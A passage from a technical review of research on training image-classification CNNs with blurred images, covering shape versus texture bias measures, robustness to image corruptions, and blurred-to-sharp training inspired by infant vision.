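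The test images also have problems. Burgert and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture photographs also contain colour and small contours, and that the texture covers the background as well as the object. They add that the icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have nudged participants towards shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the background texture in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Removing it while keeping the texture inside the object raised scores substantially across 86 networks, by about as much as training on stylised images does.

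### Four things that "shape" can mean

Claims about blur and shape often run together four properties of a network, each of which needs its own test.

| Property | A test that can detect it |
|---|---|
| Reliance on low frequencies | Remove or mask one band of frequencies at a time and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Use of outlines and local shape, such as an ear or a wheel | Show silhouettes and line drawings, or shuffle small squares of the image |
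| Use of the global arrangement of parts | Rearrange the same pieces into a different object |
| Human-like answers | Check whether the network and people get the same images wrong |

Low frequencies carry only some information about shape, but the two are easy to confuse because blur leaves some shapes visible. After a blur of σ = 4, a line one pixel wide keeps only about 10% of its contrast, while a black silhouette 100 pixels wide keeps nearly all of its contrast in the middle. Strong blur therefore erases a line drawing of a cat but leaves a silhouette with the same outline visible. It also rounds off corners, so a small square and a disc of equal area start to look alike. Background colours survive blur too, so a network can predict "airplane" from a blue sky without using the object's shape.

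Human-like answers are different again. Wolff and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares two observers' right and wrong answers on the same images:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If they actually agree on 84%, they achieve 0.16 of a possible 0.32 agreement beyond chance, so κ is 0.5. Blurring the test images with σ = 2.5 raised the OpenCLIP model's κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Much stronger blur lowered κ again, making the model's errors less like people's, even though its shape bias kept rising. Wolff and colleagues found κ well below 0.2 for Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks.

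### Suppressing one cue at a time

A network might prefer texture when shape and texture conflict, yet still need shape to classify ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations and mostly preserves strong edges. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained for 20 people and three of the networks.

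| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The same network design did much better after modern training, so this reliance is not fixed by the architecture, though they note that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the test. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour, so training either to rely more on shape could do harm.

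Their comparison of shape with texture has a weakness, because the shuffle may simply destroy more information than the filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is then

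1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

One study compared Gaussian blur with a smooth warping of the image, at matched levels of damage. All five CNNs tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which the study interprets as a stronger reliance on texture.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. A smooth warp leaves small parts more intact than shuffling does, and Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur removes more edge information than their filter does. The damage scale also depends on which measurements go into it. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since small contours and textures are both local detail, which strong blur removes. Jiang and colleagues' finding that ordinary CNNs depend on something blur removes is more directly relevant to the case for blur training.

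### The arrangement of parts

Doshi and colleagues built a stricter test for global shape. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the network classifies both animals correctly. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A network can't raise its score by getting worse at recognizing texture, because both pictures contain the same pieces.

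A ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the 72 pairs right, and a vision transformer with ordinary ImageNet training got 23.6%. SigLIP, the same type of transformer trained on images and text, got 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. BagNets, which can only use small patches of an image, got between 1.4% and 5.5%, so clues where the pieces meet are probably not enough to solve the task. In DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer trained without labels, restricting the middle layers to comparing each patch with its near neighbours made the score collapse.

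Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias a lot but brought little or no improvement on the anagrams. Across all 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64. A higher shape bias after blur training is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how an object's parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues did not make this comparison for blur training.

### Why researchers still use the score

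The main defence of the score is that it measures something narrower than people often use it to measure. Jiang and colleagues distinguish cue preference, which is the cue a network follows when two conflict, from feature reliance, which is how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary images. A network can prefer texture and still rely on shape, so Burgert and colleagues' results don't show that the original measurements were wrong. Doshi and colleagues call shape bias a valuable way of comparing models, as long as it isn't the only evidence of good shape recognition. They use a version that corrects for accuracy on shapes.

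Recent studies that use the shape-bias score mostly add other measures or limit where they apply it. Wolff and colleagues report it alongside error consistency and accuracy on distorted images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) combines it with accuracy on images stripped of colour and texture, and with a test that shuffles image patches. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) omits the score for a purely generative model because that model was not trained to categorise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a new benchmark, partly because the shape or texture in some of the original images is ambiguous.

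These defences are reasonable, but a study that gives only the ratio omits the number of shape answers, which readers need to tell whether blur training improved shape recognition or merely damaged texture recognition.

### Whether relying on shape makes a network robust

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. The painting's style replaces the original texture and gives no clue to the category, while the object's shape mostly survives. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the stylised version, where a ResNet-50 reached 79%. Training on stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81.

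The effect on robustness was mixed. In the table, the errors are relative to AlexNet's (100).

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean Corruption Error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Stylised images | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 67.6 |

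Training on stylised images alone slightly raised the overall corruption error, despite the large rise in shape bias. Clean accuracy had fallen by 16 points, however, so the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images was smaller for this network. Its errors on blurred images rose sharply. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. So a network can become much more shape-biased and still perform worse without high frequencies, which is nearly the opposite of what blur training is meant to achieve.

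Training on both kinds of image together worked much better, cutting the corruption error by 7.4 points. Further training on ordinary images only, which resembles the sharp phase of blurred-to-sharp training, reduced that improvement to 2.9 points, a loss of about 60%.

Stylising an image hides its texture, but it also makes the training set far more varied, and either change could explain the gain in robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated the two by training ResNet-18s on edge maps, which are white-on-black or black-on-white outlines without texture. It compared these with stylised photographs, stylised edge maps and blends of the two kinds of content, using 20 ImageNet categories. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% clean accuracy. The shape-bias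 column below is calculated with the usual formula from the paper's counts on 100 conflicting images.

| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
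| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Accuracy also fell by 0.5 to 7 points in four other network designs. Stylising the edge maps raised accuracy by about 10 points, and the best result came from a blend that kept some of the photographs' texture. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. In the table, stylised photographs give a higher shape bias than edge maps but fewer shape answers, which is a real example of the problem with the ratio.

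This is good evidence against the general claim that relying more on shape brings more robustness. It is weaker evidence against the same claim about coarse shape, because edge maps consist of thin lines, which blur would erase. A network trained on them may have learned to rely on a different kind of fragile detail.

In an experiment relevant to blur training, Mummadi and colleagues trained a DenseNet, another CNN design, first on edge maps and then only on ordinary photographs. It gave 164 shape answers on 400 images with conflicting shape and texture, compared with 55 after ordinary training, but its accuracy on corrupted images was no better (62.4% against 62.7%). Early training can therefore have a lasting effect on shape preference without making a network robust. However, the team also froze the first layer and used a method that discourages reliance on texture, which may have contributed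 to the lasting effect.

They also retrained an ordinary ResNet-18 on blurred images, changing only the parameters that rescale and shift its internal signals. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The filters stayed the same, so the network must already have had features that work under blur but given them too little weight. Mixed training may work partly by giving such features more weight.

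*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares many models and reports that as shape bias rises, robustness to changes of style usually improves and robustness to noise declines. Geirhos and colleagues' stylised training had improved robustness to noise, so the effect on noise robustness seems to depend on how a network acquires its shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, also compared many models and found that higher shape bias was associated with lower clean accuracy. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape-bias score near 0.5 resisted attacks best.

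Sensitivity to the global arrangement of parts may explain robustness better than shape bias does. In Doshi and colleagues' comparison, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, against 0.62 for shape bias. However, the top-scoring networks were transformers trained without labels or on images and text, and this training could have produced both the high anagram scores and the robustness.

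## Training on blurred images throughout, alone or mixed with sharp ones

Blurring every training image is the most direct way to keep a network from using fine detail, but it leaves the network poor at classifying sharp images. Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet solely on images blurred with σ = 4, and it did well only on images with about that much blur. They trained eight copies from different random starting weights, so the result isn't due to chance in a single run. When they used 1,000 categories instead of 16, the blur-only network could barely recognise sharp images.

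This looks odd, since a sharp image contains everything in its blurred version plus fine detail. A likely explanation is that a network can't learn to ignore fine detail that is missing from its training images. Its first-layer filters start with random weights, so they respond to coarse and fine patterns alike. Strongly blurred images contain almost no fine patterns, so training on them hardly changes the filters' response to fine detail. Yoshihara and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls every weight slowly towards zero, but at their settings it would only about halve this leftover response over the whole run. A sharp image then produces activity that the later layers weren't trained to handle.

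### Mixing blurred and sharp images

In mixed training, the network has to recognize images both with and without fine detail. Yoshihara and colleagues compared a network trained on their half-and-half mixture, again with σ = 4, against 6,817 answers from 170 people recruited online. The people saw sharp images, images blurred at σ = 4, 8 or 16, and two kinds of filtered image. The network recognized images across a wide range of blur about as well as the people did.

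In a side experiment, networks were trained with either the blurred or the sharp images of one category left out. They scored 78% on blurred images of the other 15 categories and 81% on sharp ones, so blur at the strength used in training lowered their accuracy by only about three points.

Mixing in images with σ drawn at random between 0 and 4, instead of a fixed σ, did not significantly change performance. The number of categories mattered more. With 1,000 categories, the network tolerated a narrower range of blur around σ = 4. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that this network had to make finer distinctions and that its first layer responded to higher frequencies. It was also trained on many more images, which gave it more chances to specialise. The tolerance of two deeper CNNs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, also stayed closer to the trained blur strength, even with 16 categories.

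### Tests other than blur

Yoshihara and colleagues tested the network on three other kinds of images that preserve shape, and mixed training helped little with any of them. This suggests that mixed training had not taught the network to recognise objects by their overall shape, which should have helped with all three.

One kind of test image keeps only a band of spatial frequencies. Subtracting a strongly blurred copy of an image from a weakly blurred copy leaves the patterns that only the stronger blur removes. These patterns are strongest at about 34 cycles per image for blurs of σ = 1 and σ = 2, and at about 9 for σ = 4 and σ = 8. Mixed training improved accuracy over a wider range of bands than the other regimens, but it had little effect on the high bands, where people still did well. A blur of σ = 4 removes the band around 34 cycles, which is part of the range that matters most to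 people, so the blurred half of the training images lacked it. The sharp half contained that band, but always together with coarser patterns, so the network never had to recognise an object from it alone.

In another test, they cut each image into a grid of 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 tiles. They shuffled the tiles in one version, greyed out alternate tiles in another, and did both in a third. Greying out tiles hides some detail but keeps the overall layout, and earlier work had found that it hardly affects people's performance. It hurt an ordinary CNN's performance more than shuffling did, and mixed training did not change this. Mixed training had taught the network to cope with losing fine detail across the whole image, but not with losing half the image.

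On the cue-conflict images, blur-only training raised shape bias the most and mixed training raised it slightly. But blur-only training also greatly lowered accuracy on stylised images, which a network has to classify by shape, so its higher shape bias looks more like a loss of texture recognition than a gain in shape recognition. Mixed training lowered that accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 categories, blur had little effect on shape bias, but those networks rarely named either the shape or the texture correctly, so their shape bias is not very informative.

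The first layer does not seem to be what limits blur-trained networks. Yoshihara and colleagues replaced it with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area, covering low to high frequencies, and got almost the same results on every test. The AlexNet design is not the limit either, at least for band-limited images, because an AlexNet trained on stylised images recognised them about as well as people did. This suggests that the networks need something from their training images that blurring does not provide.

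### One set of features or two

A network could learn to handle both blurred and sharp images by developing features that work for both, or by splitting into one part for blurred images and another for sharp ones. A split network would still classify sharp photographs by their fine detail, despite its training on blurred images.

Yoshihara and colleagues looked for shared features by giving the network a sharp image and its blurred copy and correlating the unit activity in each layer. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.84 after mixed training. It then fell from one convolutional layer to the next in the ordinary network, as these layers picked out detail that only the sharp image contained, but stayed high in the mixed-trained network. With the fixed first layer, the correlation started at the same level under both kinds of training and rose in later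 layers only with mixed training. The shared features must therefore come partly from the later layers, not just from smoother filters in the first.

They also tested whether the tolerance carried over to categories the network had seen only sharp or only blurred. For either one or eight categories, they left one type of image out of training, then tested the network on that type. Random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

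| Left out of training | Accuracy on the same type of image, affected categories (%) | Same type, other categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images of one category | 19 | 78 |
| Blurred images of eight categories | 5 | 87 |
| Sharp images of one category | 15 | 81 |
| Sharp images of eight categories | 3 | 90 |

The 19% is three times the chance level but far below 78%. With one category left out, most of the errors were trucks that the network called cars, which suggests that it had extracted something sensible from the image. With eight categories left out, accuracy on them was below chance. The network had probably learned to use blur as a clue, because no blurred training image belonged to those eight categories. This would also explain the higher scores for the other categories, since the network had only eight plausible answers to choose from. The same clue also works against a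 single missing category, so the test may understate how much the network shares between blurred and sharp images.

On balance, the evidence favours shared features, but they have limits. Brain scans suggest that in people, coarse and fine versions of the same kind of object produce separate responses early in visual processing and similar responses later. In the mixed-trained network, the average correlation between coarse and fine images of the same category never rose above 0.3, even in the final layer. The network had learned to match a sharp image with its blurred copy, which shares its coarse patterns, but not to match two images that share an object but no frequencies.

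### Jang and Tong's experiment

Jang and Tong tested mixed training on a larger scale. They trained eight network designs (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, three ResNets and CORnet-S) for 70 epochs on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, using ordinary, weakly blurred and strongly blurred training sets for each design. All the images were greyscale.

The weak blur is based on measurements of where people look while ordering coffee, making a sandwich or walking about. The distance to each object was used to estimate how out of focus a person's next target would be. Of all the images, 21.3% were blurred at σ = 1, 6.5% at σ = 2 and under 3% more strongly, while the rest were left sharp. The strong blur, which went up to σ = 8, imitates how vision becomes less sharp from its centre towards the edge. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a later review, Jang proposes that people's vision is robust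 because they often encounter such difficult viewing conditions.

In Jang and Tong's test with striped patterns, stronger blur produced a larger shift towards low frequencies. Units in the weak-blur networks preferred intermediate frequencies, while units in the strong-blur networks preferred the lowest. This supports the first half of the second premise, that mixed training can move a network towards coarse patterns. There is weaker evidence for the other half, that the network then uses those patterns to recognise shape. On the cue-conflict images, weak blur produced a small shift towards shape in all 16 categories, and strong blur raised the share of shape answers above 60%, compared with 96% for people. Maps of the image regions that most influenced one strong-blur network highlighted a bottle's cap or a dog's head, whereas the ordinary network had responded to scattered patches of texture.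 Because these regions are only parts of objects, the maps do not show that the network used the whole outline.

The results on common corruptions split into two clear groups.

| Type of damage | Strong blur helped | Strong blur did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle | |
| Digital | Elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation | Contrast, saturation |
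| Weather and similar | | Fog, frost, snow, brightness, spatter |

In total, strong blur helped with 12 of the 19 types of damage. The other two of the 14 significant gains presumably came only with weak blur. Five of the 19 types are blurs, including the Gaussian blur used in training. Strong blur helped with seven of the 14 types that aren't blurs, which is still a useful result for networks trained on no damage but blur.

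Much of this fits Yin and colleagues' account, in which fog and lowered contrast disturb the low frequencies that a blur-trained network depends on. JPEG compression is an exception, since Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter lowered accuracy on compressed images by nine points, while mixed training raised it. The filter permanently removes fine detail that a mixed-trained network can still use. Weak blur raised accuracy on all 19 corruption types, though often by less than strong blur did. It may be the better choice for a camera that has to work in fog as well as out of focus.

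Jang and Tong also tried three vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. Blur training tended to raise the transformers' shape bias and overall robustness on ImageNet-C too. In an exploratory run, an AlexNet trained on a mix of sharp images and images that grew blurrier from the centre to the edge also became more robust. Blur-trained networks became somewhat harder to attack but remained vulnerable.

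Across 17 further tests, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated images and noise, blur-trained networks were more accurate than ordinary ones. They also agreed more with people about which images were hard, but the agreement was still weak by Wolff and colleagues' measure.

Much of the article compares the networks with the brain, and the improvement there was also partial. Strong-blur networks better predicted the activity of neurons in the first two visual areas of monkeys, but not in the higher areas V4 and inferotemporal cortex, which matter more for recognising objects. A closer match to the brain does not always mean better recognition. In one comparison with human brain scans, strong-blur networks matched early visual areas better on finely detailed images because both the networks and those brain areas had trouble telling the images apart.

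### Why the two studies differ on shape

Jang and Tong see no conflict with the earlier result. They call Yoshihara and colleagues' blur moderate and compare it to their own weak blur, which also had a small effect. The formula for Gaussian blur allows a rough check of this comparison. The table shows how much amplitude remains at two frequencies, averaged over all the images in each training set.

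| Training | Sharp images (%) | Amplitude left at 10 cycles (%) | Amplitude left at 34 cycles (%) | Effect on shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong, weak blur | 69 | 97 | 84 | Small rise |
| Yoshihara and colleagues, mixed | 50 | 77 | 50 | Slight rise |
| Jang and Tong, strong blur | 20 | 69 | 36 | Rise to over 60% |
| Yoshihara and colleagues, blur-only | 0 | 53 | practically none | Larger rise, still well below people |

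As expected, shape bias increased with blur across the three mixed regimens. Blur strength clearly matters, because Jang and Tong's weak and strong training differed only in that. But blur-only training removed more detail on average than any of the mixtures and still did not produce a strong preference for shape. Unlike blur-only training, the strong mixture included blur at σ = 8, so a fifth of its images showed little beyond the largest light and dark areas.

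Differences in the data, most likely in colour, could explain some of the gap. A network trained on blurred colour photographs can still use background colour, while Jang and Tong's greyscale networks could use only differences in brightness. The number of categories probably doesn't explain the gap, because the effect of blur weakened when Yoshihara and colleagues went from 16 categories to 1,000.

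*Training convolutional neural networks with blurry images*, a conference abstract by Jeon, Parde and Tong (2025), supports this idea. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network responded to it almost as it did to a photograph of an object. If the network relies on the same features as people, the resulting image should look like the object. People recognised the images from blur-trained networks more accurately than those from ordinary ones, and blur training made a larger difference for greyscale networks than for colour ones. Jeon and colleagues suggest that colour offers networks a shortcut. The abstract reports no accuracy figures, and a recognisable image may reflect many features besides shape.

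Network design seems less important. Yoshihara and colleagues got similar results with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both of which Jang and Tong also used. Depth may matter somewhat, since Jang and Tong found that blur training improved the match to brain activity much less in a shallow version of CORnet-S than in a deep one. The best explanation at present is stronger blur, probably helped by the lack of colour. Training one network on the same strong mixture in colour and in greyscale would show how much each contributes.

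### Whether blur training carries over to other damage

An older experiment gives reason to doubt that training on any one kind of distortion helps with others. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes training ResNet-50s to sort images into 16 categories, each network on a different distortion. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but usually did badly on the rest. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, left accuracy on ordinary random noise close to chance. Training on eight distortions at once did not solve the problem. When the team left out one of the two kinds of noise, accuracy on it was only 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

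Jang and Tong say that their findings contradict this conclusion, but the detailed results narrow the disagreement. One of the 2018 networks trained on images blurred with σ drawn at random from eight levels between 0 and 40. About one image in eight was therefore left sharp, so this was also mixed training. Since its training images appear to have been greyscale, the fairest comparison is with the network that trained on sharp greyscale images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

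| Test images | Trained on sharp greyscale | Trained on blur | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp greyscale | 95.6 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Blur, σ = 7 | 24.7 | 92.6 | 49.8 |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 14.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 |
| Phase noise | 28.3 | 46.6 | 57.4 |
| Fine detail only | 16.1 | 11.9 | 48.5 |
| Rotated by 90° | 43.3 | 40.4 | 78.5 |
| Uniform noise | 7.3 | 7.3 | 45.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 6.4 | 6.2 | not tested |

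Blur training raised accuracy by 26 points on low-contrast images and by 18 points on images with phase noise, which shifts the striped patterns that make up an image so that they no longer line up. It did not improve accuracy on the two kinds of pixel noise, and it slightly lowered accuracy on rotated images and on fine detail. Averaged over the six distortions other than blur, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 25.4%. There was only one network of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

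Jang and Tong found the reverse for noise and contrast, with clear gains on noise and none on contrast. The noise results may differ because Geirhos and colleagues used a severe test. They reduced the images to 30% contrast and then added noise that shifted each pixel by up to 0.35 in either direction, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Relative to the reduced contrast, this equals noise with a standard deviation of about 0.67 on a full-contrast photograph. Networks without noise training score at chance on such images, so a moderate gain in tolerance would not show. ImageNet-C includes milder noise, on which such a gain can show. The contrast results may differ because of the training images. A blur of σ = 40 halves the amplitude at about one cycle per image and leaves a faint, almost uniform picture, so the 2018 network had practice with very low contrast, whereas Jang and Tong's strongest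 blur was σ = 8.

These numbers also provide a rare estimate of how much mixed training reduces accuracy on sharp images. The blur-trained network lost 2.4 points on sharp greyscale images, even though it saw far fewer of them in training. (It scored 86.1% on colour photographs, compared with 96.7% for a colour-trained network, but most of that gap comes from the lack of colour in training, since the sharp greyscale network scored only 90.6%.) Jang and Tong recommend blur as a standard part of training and claim "minimal downsides in performance", but they don't quantify the loss of clean accuracy in their main text. The loss could well be larger with 1,000 categories than with these 16 broad ones, because more of the distinctions depend on fine detail.

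The most direct comparison of blur with other kinds of image damage comes from Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in the Vision Sciences Society poster abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images*. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on 16 categories with blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, or snow, fog and rain. They then found the strongest blur and noise at which each network could still classify an image, and compared these limits with those of 20 people per condition. Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped a lot with noise and modestly with blur, and it brought the networks' limits closest to people's. Weather training helped noticeably less.

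Parde and colleagues think that severity matters more than the kind of damage, since networks trained on mild noise did about as poorly as the weather-trained ones. Similarly, strong blur had the larger effect on robustness to noise and reliance on shape in the 2024 study. These findings are not fully independent, because Tong is an author of both studies and of the 2025 abstract. The 2026 abstract also reports limits only for blur and noise, so the comparison leaves out any tolerance of snow or fog gained from weather training. Strong blur did not help in those conditions.

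## Going from blurred to sharp, and whether the order matters

Blurred-to-sharp training, unlike mixed training, works only if the network keeps its tolerance of blur while it trains on sharp images. Small CNNs have kept this tolerance for faces but not for most other objects. Even with faces, they did better when blurred and sharp images were mixed at random.

### The idea from infant vision

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that poor eyesight at birth may be useful later. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) gives newborn acuity as below 20/600, which means that a newborn has to be within 20 feet of something that an adult with normal sight can make out from 600 feet. Vogelsang and colleagues suggested that blurry input leads the brain to combine information over larger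 areas of the image, which it later needs to do to judge how the parts of a face fit together.

Some of the evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts, who can't see patterns until they have surgery. *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear* (Jang and Tong, 2021) describes patients treated between the ages of 2 and 12 months. Years later, they could notice a change to a single facial feature but were severely impaired at noticing a change in how the features were arranged. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes such deficits as permanent even after treatment at four months, although the ability to notice how features are arranged doesn't fully mature until adolescence. Katzhendler and Weinshall mention a child who had surgery after the age of four and a half and regained normal vision, but struggled to recognise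 whole faces.

The standard explanation for why children who gain sight late have difficulty with faces is a critical period, a stretch of early life when the brain must see faces to learn to process them normally. Vogelsang and colleagues instead attributed the difficulty to the sharpness of the children's first views. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* explains that the retina keeps maturing during the years of blindness, so these children start with sharper vision than newborns have and skip most of the blurry stage. Their difficulties fit both explanations because they missed both early faces and early blur, but an experimenter can remove one without the other in a simulation.

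### The face experiment

Vogelsang and colleagues trained a variant of AlexNet to identify people from photographs of their faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall later repeated the experiment with 438 people, using 100 greyscale photographs of each person, and every photograph was 100 pixels wide. Both teams compared four schedules. The last column is based on Yoshihara and colleagues' summary of the original results.

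| Schedule | First 250 epochs | Last 250 epochs | Faces the network could recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred-to-sharp | Blurred | Sharp | A wide range, from blurred to sharp |
| Sharp-only | Sharp | Sharp | Sharp ones |
| Sharp-to-blurred | Sharp | Blurred | Blurred ones |
| Blur-only | Blurred | Blurred | Blurred ones |

The blur had a width of σ = 4, which on a 100-pixel image is as strong as σ = 9 on a 224-pixel one. It halves the amplitude at just under 5 cycles per image. That is probably blurrier than a newborn's view of a parent. Normal adult sight resolves about 30 cycles per degree of visual angle, so 20/600 corresponds to about one. A face 16 cm wide, seen from half a metre away, spans about 18 degrees, which allows up to 18 cycles across the face. The simulated blur is closer to a newborn's view of someone two metres away. (Newborns are also poor at seeing faint contrasts,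 which narrows the gap.)

After training, the experimenters blurred the test faces by different amounts, from σ = 0 to σ = 4, and combined the accuracies. Blurred-to-sharp training gave the best combined score. The network also developed larger receptive fields in its first layer. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that affects its response. In Katzhendler and Weinshall's copy of the network, every first-layer filter covers 22 × 22 pixels, so a larger receptive field means the learned weights spread over more of that square.

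The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) reports that receptive fields grew whenever blurred images appeared, even briefly, and did not shrink when sharp images followed. If that held generally, it would explain how the fourth premise could be true, because the first layer would keep responding most strongly to coarse patterns.

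### Katzhendler and Weinshall's objection

Katzhendler and Weinshall got the same results from the four schedules but interpreted them differently. Blurred-to-sharp training did worse than sharp-only training on sharp faces. It did better only on the combined score, which included blurred faces that the sharp-only network had never trained on.

Katzhendler and Weinshall argued that if blurred faces count in the test because adults need to recognise them, then adults must also see them regularly, and a fair simulation of a child with sharp early vision should include them in training. They added a fifth schedule, which mixed sharp and blurred versions of every photograph throughout training. They kept the number of training steps the same, so over 500 epochs this network saw as many blurred images and as many sharp ones as the blurred-to-sharp network, only at different times. Averaged over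 ten training runs, it was more accurate than the blurred-to-sharp network at every level of blur.

Early blur might still help by preparing a network for training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images. To test this, Katzhendler and Weinshall trained one network on blurred images for 250 epochs and then on the mixture for 500, and another on the mixture alone for 500. The first network had 50% more training in total and saw twice as many blurred images, yet it was less accurate across the whole range of blur (three runs each). They suspect that blurred images move the random starting weights into a poor position. In their title they call this a bad local minimum, meaning a set of weights that no small change can improve, although much better sets exist elsewhere. This explanation is a guess, because their experiments compare accuracy and not the loss around the final weights.

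They also questioned whether the blurred test faces were a good stand-in for distant ones, since a distant face is small as well as lacking in detail. They shrank the test faces to as little as 12% of their original width, choosing sizes that left about as much detail as the blur had, and placed each in the middle of a blank frame. The sharp-only network now beat the blurred-to-sharp one at every size. When training also included shrunken faces, starting with sharp images worked at least as well as starting with blurred ones. This comparison was uneven, because the network that started sharp had 500 epochs of training that included shrunken faces and the other had only 250.

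That left the larger receptive fields, which should help with new faces if they improve the processing of whole faces. Katzhendler and Weinshall tested this by training a linear classifier on the activity in each hidden layer of the trained networks, using people the networks had never seen. Features from the sharp-only network gave better results, and weaker blur narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Sharp-only features also transferred better to photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene and 102 kinds of flower, although features learned from faces helped little with flowers in either network. The larger receptive fields therefore brought no visible benefit, but the blurred-to-sharp network had trained on sharp images for only half as long, which may account for some of the difference.

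Their letter *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019) also raised the objection in the journal that had published the original study. Supporters of the developmental hypothesis answer that the infant order may be a compromise between the best possible performance and what biology can provide. This is reasonable for infants, whose eyes can't alternate between blurred and sharp vision from the first day, but it gives no reason to prefer that order when training a classifier, because a programmer can mix blurred and sharp images from the start. Supporters also suggest that low-resolution images might provide a common basis for coping with many kinds of change to an image, though they accept that this still needs rigorous proof. Early blur did not help with one such change, shrinking the image.

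Katzhendler and Weinshall say that the hypothesis could still be true of people, but their results weaken the case for acting on the simulations. The National Eye Institute article suggests that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. Acting on that suggestion would need much stronger evidence.

### Faces keep the benefit, other objects lose it

Vogelsang and colleagues had tested only faces. Jang and Tong trained separate AlexNets on faces and on objects. Both kinds of network went through the same five stages, starting with images blurred at σ = 8, then 4, 2 and 1, and ending with sharp images. The face network learned to identify 395 celebrities and spent 100 epochs on each stage. The object network learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories and spent ten epochs on each stage, since it had about ten times as many images per category. All the images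 were greyscale and 224 pixels wide. Control networks trained on sharp images for the same number of epochs.

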